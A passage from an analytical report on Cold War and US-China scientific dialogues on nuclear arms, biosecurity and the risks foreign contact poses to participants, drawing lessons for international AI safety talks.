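| Their advice decided the matter | Soviet officials began to use the same argument | Leaders had other reasons to sign, and could have heard the argument from American officials |

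A memo that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972 is the most direct document on the third step. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes it from the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies that dealt with these problems, and that negotiators had used several of their proposals in international agreements. He listed six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union later violated in secret. But he was reporting to the academy on 15 years of work he had helped lead, so he had every reason to judge it generously. His memo shows that the channel existed and that he thought it worked, but not what Brezhnev made of the advice.

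Better evidence that scientists influenced Soviet leaders may not exist. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994), notes on a conversation with Evangelista while he was writing his book, records that the Soviet archives held less than he might have hoped. He therefore relies heavily on interviews and on timing. Soviet leaders came to understand the case against missile defence in the same years that well-connected Soviet scientists were making it.

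The Foreign Service Journal (2020) gives an account that fits badly with this, saying that Soviet leaders had doubtless never heard a detailed explanation of how offence and defence interact before McNamara's talk, because the military kept nuclear doctrine to itself. If that is right, the scientists' three years of persuasion had not reached the Soviet leadership by 1967. The journal probably overstates how new the subject was to them, since British ministers had raised missile defence with Kosygin four months before McNamara's talk. Even so, Kosygin's reaction to the talk suggests that any success the scientists had with him came later.

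Kubbig is more confident than Evangelista. Using sources that nobody had studied systematically, he concludes that the Americans in Pugwash and the study group caused a "radical change" in Moscow's position on missile defence. "Radical" seems too strong, given what Kosygin was already willing to discuss in 1967. Kubbig's other conclusion, that the scientists did much to prepare the ideas behind the 1972 agreements, is easier to accept.

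Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may have influenced policy directly. They explain that it is hard to say more because many of the relevant documents are still secret and an informal channel leaves few traces when it works. This caution seems about right. It also applies to AI dialogues, whose archives won't open for decades.

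### Other reasons to sign

Money was one reason Soviet leaders gave up missile defence. At lunch on the last day at Glassboro, Kosygin told Johnson that he had to present a three-year budget and that many people were asking him for more than he could give, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But submarines and bombers were expensive too, so cost alone doesn't explain why Soviet leaders built more of those weapons and gave up this one.

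Technical failure better explains why the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. By then Soviet projects had disappointed, and some internal assessments called effective defence unworkable. If all of Brezhnev's advisers told him this, he had almost nothing to lose by signing, whatever he thought of the American theory that missile defences were destabilising. Evangelista believes a good deal of misplaced optimism about missile defence remained in Moscow. If so, the leaders needed some other reason to stop. The surviving evidence doesn't settle which is true.

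Opposition in the United States mattered too, mainly through its effect on the American position. Congress would not have funded the full missile defence system, and many supporters of a smaller one valued it chiefly as something to trade. So Nixon was offering to give up defences he could not have built.

Both governments also got a reasonable bargain. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in offensive missiles, and the treaty let it keep its defences around Moscow. The United States slowed a Soviet missile build-up while continuing to put several warheads on each of its own missiles. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted some arms control success, and they could get one on missile defence.

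The scientists were still relevant, because even a leader eager for an agreement has to choose what to agree to, and physicists he trusts can tell him that a particular concession is safe. But American officials were making the same case by 1967 and would have repeated it during SALT. The chance that the Soviet Union would have refused to sign without its scientists' advice is slightly under half. That is still a large possible effect for a few dozen people with a small budget. It is also the most famous success of its kind, so it shows roughly the best that such contact can do and is weak evidence about the average dialogue.

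The treaty itself did less than its supporters hoped. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, and in 1972 neither country was planning a defence that could have stopped a full attack. The treaty's main benefit was probably that it made later agreements easier. When the United States withdrew in 2002, Vladimir Putin said this left him no choice but to improve Russia's offensive missiles. He may have wanted to improve them anyway, but the scientists of 1964 had predicted just this reaction.

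### The test ban of 1963

Scientists had a more official role, and more difficulty, in the talks on nuclear testing. In the summer of 1958 the American, British and Soviet governments sent teams of scientists to Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. The teams agreed on a network of monitoring stations, and political negotiations opened in October.

The American delegation then presented new evidence that the network might need more stations and asked whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground hole. Von Hippel writes that the Soviets found it hard to believe the Americans would change their position on scientific grounds alone. The talks broke down in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

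When the governments returned to the subject, they left out underground tests, the problem the scientists had failed to solve. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. Underground tests stayed legal because the Soviets would not accept the inspections the Americans wanted. Public fear of fallout gave both leaders a strong reason to agree to ban the other tests.

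Scientists had done much to make that danger known, and Pugwash was one of the first places where scientists from East and West discussed it together. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also wrote Nikita Khrushchev a series of letters warning about contamination. A speaker in To Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* says such warnings "virtually created" the negotiations. That claim gives too little credit to the frightened public. It also isn't evidence that foreign contact helped, since Sakharov could write to Khrushchev without attending a conference.

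### Soviet advice against copying Star Wars

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for defences in space that critics called Star Wars. The two countries had now swapped positions on missile defence. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to American colleagues asking whether they still opposed it.

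In the letter, the committee recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet ones in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and would feed an arms race, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. This is Soviet evidence for the first step of the ABM story, but the committee had reason to flatter the Americans because it was trying to recruit them. Only the Federation of American Scientists replied directly, and the two groups began to visit each other.

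Velikhov hoped to influence the American debate, but von Hippel, then the federation's chairman, judges the committee's direct effect on it negligible. The committee had more effect in the Soviet Union, where one of the heads of the missile industry had already proposed putting interceptors in orbit. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, led studies that advised against copying Reagan's program and recommended cheaper countermeasures that would defeat any American system. According to von Hippel, this helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to promise an "asymmetric response" instead of a Soviet Star Wars. When the committee published its analysis in 1986, angry citizens wrote in to demand that the authors be prosecuted for giving away the plan.

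The Soviet scientists could probably have reached this conclusion without American help. Velikhov had joined official reviews of space-based defence that exposed its weaknesses, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). The Americans more likely gave him and Sagdeev extra confidence and some understanding of American politics. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, argued that Congress would lose interest in SDI once both sides were cutting their missiles, so the Soviets did not need to settle SDI first. Gorbachev was still insisting on limits to SDI when he met Reagan in Reykjavik 18 months later. He dropped the condition for medium-range missiles in February 1987, the same month Sakharov publicly urged him to stop tying missile cuts to SDI.

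One Soviet document from these years does have a foreign source. In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty at the United Nations to ban anti-satellite weapons. According to von Hippel, the draft drew a good deal from a model treaty that Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried, had helped write. Garwin had discussed such a ban with Velikhov earlier that year.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

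Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan refused. American opponents of a ban had long argued that the Soviets could cheat with small underground explosions, which might look like earthquakes on instruments outside the Soviet Union or not register at all. Better instruments could partly address this objection, because high-frequency signals make it easier to tell an explosion from an earthquake. But the instruments had to be near the test site, deep inside the Soviet Union.

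Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote to both leaders in early 1986 to ask whether private groups could do it. The Soviet foreign ministry said no. Stone suggested he try the Academy of Sciences, where Velikhov was already looking for a similar project.

Von Hippel saw the difference between the two routes that April. He and a group of legislators visited the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who served tea and cookies and exchanged polite statements with them. Then he took them to Velikhov, whose first question was "Do you have any good ideas?" They agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month. There Velikhov got government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with Cochran's organisation. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

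The scientists helped Gorbachev show, mainly to Washington, that he would allow outside checks on his halt to nuclear testing. They did not persuade him to stop testing, because he had already stopped. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests if the Soviets did likewise. Von Hippel and colleagues, two of whom helped organise the monitoring project, say that Soviet openness dramatically affected the House. Von Hippel had earlier judged that the project probably did more politically than the Soviet pause in testing, because it showed before the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles that Moscow would accept monitoring on Soviet soil.

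The effect on American policy was slow. Finding enough votes in the Senate took six more years. The test ban treaty that followed in 1996 has still not entered into force, although every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has observed it since 1998.

### Cold War conditions and AI

Influential Soviet scientists could speak to their leaders in person. Velikhov travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, and became a close adviser. Evangelista thinks that Soviet respect for scientists gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. The centralised Soviet state could also act quickly once its leader was convinced. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the same access, and whether Chinese leaders could follow their advice over the objections of the security establishment. There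 is no public sign that even Andrew Yao could get a ministry's refusal reversed, as Velikhov in effect did for Cochran.

Contact was also scarcer in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere besides Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Chinese and American researchers now have many other channels, so Evangelista doubts that contacts between their arms control scientists are as "special". One more AI dialogue probably adds less than one more early Pugwash meeting did.

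Nuclear weapons also produce physical signals that scientists can measure. A seismometer can record the shaking from an explosion, whoever owns the instrument. In July 1989, Soviet physicists in a helicopter detected the nuclear warhead of a cruise missile on a Soviet warship from as far as 70 metres away. AI produces few signals like these. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a more dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who tests a model learns about only one version, and the developer can retrain it the next day.

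AI researchers could easily repeat the experience of Geneva in 1958. Methods for testing AI change much faster than seismology did, so new findings will keep undermining agreed standards, and the side that presents them will seem to be changing the terms after agreeing to them. It would be safer to begin with a narrow technical question, such as whether the same test for biological misuse gives the same result in Shanghai and London.

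In each success, a leader already wanted something the scientists could help him get. Khrushchev and Kennedy wanted relief from the outcry over fallout, Brezhnev wanted an agreement, and Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race he could not afford. On AI, Xi wants safeguards but not a slowdown, and Donald Trump has rejected international control. The two governments' interests are closer on hackers and other non-state actors, so scientific advice has a better chance there. Even there, other disputes can get in the way. Chinese complaints about American chip controls are now an obstacle, much as Kosygin's complaints about Vietnam were.

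The biggest difference between missile defences and advanced AI may be their commercial value. Missile defences were expensive, had no civilian use and probably didn't work, so a leader lost little by giving them up. Advanced AI works, and China's planners want it throughout the economy within a few years. Asking either government to hold it back is more like asking for deep cuts in offensive missiles in 1972, and Pugwash probably had little influence on what was agreed about those missiles.

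Commercial interest can also help. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Over the next two decades Russia turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations, and earned about $17 billion. The deal is one of the easiest Cold War cases to trace to a single conversation, and it succeeded partly because Russia profited from the safer choice. Similarly, Chinese AI companies might welcome foreign safety tests if passing them opened foreign markets.

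Private companies also make agreement harder. Governments were the only customers for missile defences and could end a programme by refusing to pay for it. Today companies decide what to train and when to release it, so a leader who has been persuaded must still make them comply. But the companies' own scientists can attend the meetings and act on what they hear. Cochran's group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy without waiting for Washington to negotiate, although it needed American permission to ship the seismometers. Two AI laboratories could arrange a joint test in much the same way.

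The ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, eight years after the first serious arguments against missile defence, and those arguments were still as good as they had been in 1964. On that schedule, the concerns scientists raised at the first IDAIS meeting in 2023 would lead to a treaty in 2031, about models that nobody at the meeting had seen. The seismologists were much faster because Gorbachev was already waiting for a project like theirs, and they were taking measurements in Kazakhstan less than two months after the workshop in Moscow.

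## What came of Western engagement with China's nuclear and biosecurity experts?

In 1994 China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. Two years later it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the first multilateral agreement in which it accepted a verifiable limit on its own arsenal. By then, American scientists and foundations had spent about a decade helping to train Chinese arms control experts, some of whom worked on the treaty. Signing it is therefore the best candidate for a case in which foreign contact changed Chinese policy, although pressure from other governments explains more of the decision.

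### Arms control experts and the test ban

China had few arms control specialists in the early 1980s. Several of the first came from the nuclear weapons programme, whose physicists understood the subject. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a history by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, mentions two of them, Du Xiangwan and Sun Xiangli. Du, a vice president of China's nuclear weapons academy, took part in Pugwash seminars in Beijing. Sun was a master's student at the academy's theoretical institute, later held visiting posts at Stanford University, and became the academy's director of arms control research. American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, paid for some of the fellowships and meetings that built the field.

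Foreign engagement and China's own needs both helped create this community of arms control experts. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992, and it needed people who could negotiate such agreements and carry them out. In 1997 the foreign ministry opened a department for arms control while it was cutting staff elsewhere.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked in a 1996 article whether China's new arms control policies came from learning or from adaptation. A government learns when it changes its mind about how security works, for instance by concluding that a limit on its own weapons can make it safer. It adapts when its goals stay the same but it behaves differently because its incentives have changed. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of what China had done by then. The distinction matters to funders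 of dialogues because a government that has only adapted may change back when the pressure stops.

*Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000), which draws on interviews with Chinese officials, gives the fullest account of the test ban decision. The army and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to stop testing. The foreign ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a treaty would also help to restrain the United States and Russia. Sha Zukang, China's disarmament ambassador, took this case to the military leadership. China's top leaders sided with the ministry.

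By then China was under heavy pressure. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are near the Chinese test site, formally protested. France resumed testing that autumn, but after it finished in January 1996, China was again the only country testing. When Beijing announced its own halt in July, it said it was responding partly to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

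The treaty also required less of a sacrifice from China than it appeared to. China carried out six tests in the 25 months before it stopped, about twice its usual pace. One took place in October 1994, during the week Hecker was a guest of the weapons academy, and nobody told him. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose book Hecker cites, that test demonstrated the principles for a lighter warhead, which later let China put several warheads on one missile.

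All this fits adaptation better than learning. Gill and Medeiros note that the public justification was about national interest and showed little evidence of a new belief in cooperative security. They also suspect that Beijing had decided in principle to sign by 1993 or earlier. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston later proposed a middle position, that China's leaders cared about their standing among other states for its own sake. This would explain why isolation hurt, but most of the credit would then go to governments and world opinion, and little to the people who ran fellowships.

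The experts probably supplied competence. The foreign ministry could argue with generals about verification because it had people who understood it, and the arms control community also included army officers. Zou Yunhua, a serving officer, wrote in January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development". Contact with American laboratories may also have made the ban easier for weapons scientists to accept. They told Hecker that autumn that they planned to maintain their warheads without tests in much the way the Americans did. Li Bin, a Chinese nuclear expert, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2011 that the test ban talks had demonstrated the importance of US-China nuclear dialogue, but he was including official talks as well as unofficial ones. China would very probably have signed without the foreign training, though perhaps later and with a less capable delegation.

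### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

Chinese weapons scientists were interested in nuclear safety well before Washington was willing to discuss it with them. In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had run Los Alamos before Hecker, visited the Chinese test site as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a warhead without authority. Agnew passed on the request, but American officials refused, saying the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with the locks from Russia instead.

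*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the formal exchanges to a State Department request in July 1994. Hecker wanted them to resemble the American programme with Russia's weapons laboratories, in which scientists first did basic research together and moved to sensitive subjects once they trusted each other. Yang Fujia, the Shanghai physicist who had arranged most of the early visits, advised him that if he came as a scientist he could deal directly with the weapons academy, but as an official he would have to go through the military commission in Beijing, with "no mixing".

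Six agencies in Washington supervised the programme and confined it largely to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. The weapons designers Hecker had met lost interest, or at least fell out of contact. The main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and record-keeping to guard nuclear material.

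It ended within a year. In 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents showing that China had details of American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced. A House committee under Christopher Cox finished the classified version of its report in January 1999, concluding that China had stolen design information it could use in its next missiles. In March, after *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

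China did obtain secrets by spying. A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed this in April 1999 and judged that the information had probably sped up Chinese weapons development, more by guiding China's own designs than by letting it copy American ones. But nobody has shown that China got the secrets through the exchanges. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchanges, replied that they had elaborate controls from the beginning. The Jeremiah panel wanted a separate assessment of scientific contacts and pointed to their possible value for safety and nonproliferation. Congress ignored this advice, and China cut off contact with the American laboratories.

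In 2004 both sides wanted to resume the exchange between their weapons laboratories. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had persuaded too many people that only China had gained. The letter never came, and the exchange did not resume.

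Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institute resumed, and its results are easier to see. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016, a nuclear security training centre opened near Beijing, set up with the Obama administration's help. Hecker found security lax or non-existent when he first visited the institute in 1994, and he says it has changed dramatically since.

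Hecker also believes that American contact changed minds. He says his Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and that it took several visits and workshops to convince them otherwise. This would be learning in Johnston's sense. But by Hecker's own account, one of the most senior, Hu Side, was already keen in January 2004 to work on terrorist threats to the Olympics, and hosting the Games would have made any government think about security. It is more plausible that the foreigners taught China how to protect its nuclear material than that they persuaded it of the need to do so.

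Hecker spent decades building these contacts and has reason to think well of them, but he acknowledges that he can't be sure how much the military sites adopted, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Chinese weapons scientists had also been working with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s. That work continued after the American exchange ended in 1999 and was still going on in 2020. Hecker found few references in Russian sources to joint work on security or safety, so the end of the American exchange seems to have left the Chinese scientists with a partner that seldom raised the subject.

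### The nuclear dialogue of 2004–2019

The US Defense Department paid for nearly all of a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy that began in 2004 and usually met twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. The Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the army and the other with the foreign ministry. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed the whole series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, written for the Pacific Forum, a Honolulu institute that ran most of it. They describe the dialogue's main failure plainly, although both took part and Santoro helped to organise it.

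The first four or five years went largely on vocabulary.

| Term | What Americans meant | What it meant to Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate | Blackmail and coercion |
| Strategic stability | Neither side gains by using nuclear weapons or racing to build them | A broad relationship in which the United States makes room for China's rise |
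| Transparency | Openness that prevents miscalculation | Telling a stronger enemy how many targets it has to hit |

People working on AI now have the same trouble with *anquan*, and this record suggests they should budget years for it.

After that the talks became frank. Chinese participants began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans, and officers from the missile forces moved from seats along the wall to the table. The Chinese revealed that Beijing had debated whether to keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first if its missiles came under conventional attack, and had decided to keep it. In one session, they said that destroying American satellites early in a war would calm the conflict, because the United States would be unable to fight and have to back off. The Americans answered that it could escalate the war, and might in some circumstances even justify a nuclear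 response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. If that warning reached Chinese war planners, it may have justified the whole series of talks, but nobody outside China knows whether it did.

American sponsors mainly wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks, and it didn't. Chinese participants gave several reasons. They expected American officials to press for numbers that China, as the weaker power, preferred to hide. They did not want nuclear weapons to dominate China's relationship with the United States as they had dominated Moscow's. Later they said that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well.

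The last argument annoyed the Americans, who were partly responsible for it. In 2010 Washington offered a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy only through official channels, hoping to draw Beijing into official talks, and Beijing declined. A few years later Beijing declined an official briefing on THAAD, a missile defence system for South Korea, but Chinese experts then received one at the unofficial dialogue. American officials were thus explaining their policy to China without Chinese officials having to explain anything in return. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly favoured official talks, but one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us".

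China failed to host its sessions in 2018 and 2019, and it sent less senior people to Hawaii. The American side suspended the series in 2019. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro) concludes that unofficial talks should be neither a sideshow to official ones nor a substitute for them. That is sensible, but a sponsor can enforce it only if it is prepared to withhold something the other side wants, and the Americans did so consistently only at the end. Officials from the two countries met on arms control in November 2023, but China suspended those talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. Unofficial nuclear meetings continue, though the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) reports that disputes about other subjects, such as trade, still hinder them.

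### The Tianjin guidelines and the 2026 biosecurity statement

The link between expert and official texts is clearer in biosecurity, though there the official proposal came first. By 2016 China had proposed that members of the Biological Weapons Convention draw up a model code of conduct for scientists. Tianjin University developed the idea, then refined it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and a global network of science academies. In July 2021 they published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles on topics such as training, managing risky research and deciding what to publish.

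In its February 2023 paper on Xi's Global Security Initiative, China's foreign ministry encouraged everyone involved to refer to the guidelines "on a voluntary basis". So within two years, a text that experts wrote with Americans was cited in a statement of Xi's foreign policy. But the Chinese government had wanted a code before Johns Hopkins was involved. The Americans and the academies improved its content and made it look more international, and China could then promote it abroad as a Chinese contribution. Members of the convention did not formally endorse the guidelines at their 2022 review conference.

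The guidelines don't bind any laboratory. China's binding rules come from its Biosecurity Law, which the legislature passed in October 2020, during the pandemic and nine months before the guidelines appeared.

NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) asks for more than the earlier text. It came out of Track 2 talks between the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, the ministry-linked body that also co-hosted the nuclear dialogue. It calls for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. It says nobody should ever create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. It also asks for technical safeguards on AI models that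 could help someone misuse biology.

The foreign ministry probably had no objection to any of this, given the association's ties, but that does not mean China has adopted it. Other agencies regulate Chinese laboratories and DNA companies, and there is no public sign that the statement has led to a new Chinese requirement. A compulsory screening rule would be good evidence of transfer if its drafters had consulted the association.

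### What China would change, and its nuclear build-up

China accepted foreign ideas most readily when they made its own facilities safer without limiting its power. Guarding plutonium better costs money but doesn't require giving up warheads, and the civilian nuclear institute had both the authority and the technical staff to do it. Agreeing to the test ban, which did limit China's power, required a ministry that wanted the treaty, a nearly finished series of tests and the embarrassment of being the last country testing. None of these factors helped with transparency. The army saw secrecy as protection, the foreign ministry had no strong reason to oppose the army, and China was used to being the exception among the nuclear powers.

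American politics mattered as much as Chinese politics, so an organiser needs to study more than Beijing's factions. The laboratory exchange had willing partners in China, but an attempt to revive it in 2004 failed because the US government would not write a particular phrase.

China's arsenal has since grown far beyond what the dialogue's participants led Americans to expect. The US Defense Department put the number of warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in 2024. Santoro and Gromoll report that Chinese participants stressed that Beijing did not and would not seek parity with the United States. Some may have been deceiving their hosts, but a simpler explanation is that they described a policy that a few people above them later changed. But they also gave Americans some reason to expect growth, saying repeatedly that China would build more if American missile defences and precision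 weapons improved, and that, unlike the Soviet Union, it could afford to.

The arms control community did not stop the build-up of new missiles, which is strong evidence that well-connected experts will not hold back a programme the leadership considers vital. It is weaker evidence against pursuing narrower aims. China's nuclear material is better guarded than it was in 1994, and that security matters more as the stock grows.

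Kimmel, a former American diplomat, argued in September 2026 that China's refusal to negotiate nuclear limits while it is behind is the closest parallel to AI, where it is also behind. He asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Six participants in the unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The samples are tiny and came mostly from his own contacts, but the officials' caution matches the nuclear record.

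If Chinese leaders think about AI as they did about warheads, they will resist a cap on capability at least until they have caught up. They might still accept help securing model weights against theft or testing models for biological misuse, since this work is more like guarding plutonium than limiting warheads. When a Chinese scientist says in private that the country is not racing to build superintelligence, the Americans present should ask what would change that.

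## Does foreign support endanger or discredit the people it is meant to help?

Contact with foreigners can get a person arrested, banned from travel or removed from their post. It can discredit the idea that person argues for, if officials come to see AI safety as a foreign plot. It can also lead experts to avoid the subject because they can't tell what the authorities will tolerate. There is no public evidence that China has punished anyone for working with foreigners on AI safety. There are clearer signs that the idea of a general AI slowdown has been damaged and that researchers are keeping their distance.

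Foreign support usually becomes dangerous to its recipients when someone at home gains from accusing them, such as a political rival or a security service that wants to show it is catching spies. The accuser needs some true fact to build on, and a foreign grant or a trip abroad is enough. Foreign support discredits an idea when the supporters also want something else, because accepting the idea then looks like giving in on the other matter too. It can also silence people without anyone accusing them. People who don't know which foreign contacts are allowed will avoid even some that are, and the sponsor will see only fewer applications or a polite refusal.

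### George Soros's China fund, 1986–1989

George Soros, a Hungarian-born American investor, set up a foundation in communist Hungary in 1984 and then tried to repeat its success in China. In *Underwriting Democracy*, Soros (1991) describes starting a fund there with Chen Yizi, who ran an institute for economic reform. Bao Tong, the chief aide to the reformist leader Zhao Ziyang, approved it on the spot. The fund made 40 grants in its first year and 209 in its second, when more than 2,000 people applied.

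Bao's enemies used the fund against him by compiling a dossier that accused Soros of being a CIA agent. A high Party council decided to close the fund and return the money. Zhao overruled the council, but a senior security service official replaced Chen.

Soros knew nothing about the dossier. He was pleased to see Chen go because he thought Chen had been giving too many grants to his own institute. Chinese applicants soon realised that the political police were in charge of the fund and began to stay away. Soros recalls in Financial Advisor's *The AI Threat to Open Societies* that nobody dared to tell him why until a grant recipient visited him in New York and explained, at considerable personal risk.

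Zhao lost power in May 1989 after opposing the use of force against the student protesters in Tiananmen Square. According to Soros, the Party then drew up three charges against Zhao, including treason, a capital crime, for allowing the fund to operate. Soros wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, and offered to come to China to clear his name. When the letter appeared in a digest of Party documents, Soros took it as a sign that the Party had dropped the treason charge.

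Zhao never stood trial, but he spent the rest of his life under house arrest, and Bao served seven years in prison on other charges. A former member of Chen's institute told New Tang Dynasty Television that the authorities also held more than a dozen of the institute's staff and questioned them for evidence against Zhao, according to Chinascope's *Zhao Ziyang*. Chinascope is a partisan source, but that summer newspapers reported arrests of people linked to the fund. Others spent years trying to clear their records.

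Zhao would have fallen over Tiananmen without the fund, but it gave his enemies a ready-made charge, which they had started using long before the protests. Soros later decided that the fund had been a mistake, because his Chinese partners belonged to a Party faction and could not be open with him, and that he should have just given the money to Chen's institute. That might have attracted less attention, but people looking for a CIA plot could have cited a foreign grant to a reformers' think tank just as easily.

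Someone close to the leadership can carry an idea from an AI dialogue to the top, but is also the person most worth attacking. Andrew Yao probably has little to fear while Xi Jinping praises him in public. Zhao's approval protected the fund in the same way, but only while Zhao himself was safe.

### Igor Sutyagin and Haleh Esfandiari

Igor Sutyagin, who had no powerful patron, studied weapons at the Moscow institute that Georgy Arbatov had led. He added to a small salary by writing reports for a British consultancy called Alternative Futures. In October 1999 the FSB, Russia's security service, arrested him for treason and said the consultancy was a cover for American military intelligence. Sutyagin replied that he had used only public sources and knew of no link to any intelligence service.

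The case against Sutiagin rested on 38 sets of material. According to Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the case of Igor Sutiagin* (2004), the first court sent the case back because it could not tell what information he was accused of passing on. Defence ministry experts then found no state secrets in 29 of the sets. Four more contained secrets available in public sources, which left five. His lawyers said the FSB had sent some of his published sources to the wrong experts, so the people judging those five sets never saw those sources.

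Neither Sutyagin nor his institute had clearance to see secrets. But at his trial in 2004, the judge would not let the jury decide where his information came from. She asked them instead whether he had met the foreigners and taken their money, which he had never denied. The jury found him guilty, and the court gave him 15 years, the longest sentence for treason since Soviet times.

Respectable supporters did not help Sutyagin much. A vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences offered to act as his guarantor so that he could await trial at home, but the FSB refused, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Sutyagin v. Russia* (2011). He was already living in London, after a 2010 prisoner exchange, when the European court ruled that his trial had not been independent or impartial and awarded him 20,000 euros. Russia's Supreme Court upheld his conviction despite that ruling,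 TASS reported.

It remains unclear who was behind the consultancy. If it worked for an intelligence service, its staff put Sutyagin in danger by deceiving him, which an honest sponsor would not do. If it didn't, he went to prison for summarising published material for an ordinary client. He had no good way to tell which was true, and neither does a Chinese researcher who receives an offer from an unfamiliar foreign foundation. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers even unclassified documents and data that bear on national security. A paid report on how Chinese laboratories test their models might qualify, even if it drew only on public papers.

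The Russian government also appeared to be using the case to intimidate academics and journalists, according to Human Rights Watch (2004). A weak case intimidates at least as well as a strong one, because other scholars learn from it that being careful with secrets won't protect them.

In Iran, the authorities jailed an organiser, Haleh Esfandiari, an Iranian-born scholar who ran the Middle East programme at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. In December 2006, robbers took her passport as she was on her way to the airport after visiting her mother in Tehran. Intelligence ministry officials then questioned her for weeks and would not let her leave the country. They jailed her from 8 May to 21 August 2007, and she spent those 105 days in solitary confinement, according to The Daily Wildcat's *Former prison captive speaks*. In *Held in My Homeland*, Esfandiari writes that a magistrate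 accused her of endangering national security because she had organised conferences in Washington.

Her interrogators believed that Iranian academics and journalists were planning a "velvet revolution" like those in Georgia and Ukraine, according to the Wilson Center's *They Tried to Break My Spirit*. She told the Wilson Center after her return that they suspected her of inviting Iranian scholars in order to build "a network of academics to introduce to policymakers and the press". That is roughly what a dialogue organiser does, but the interrogators were wrong to think the network was meant to overthrow the government.

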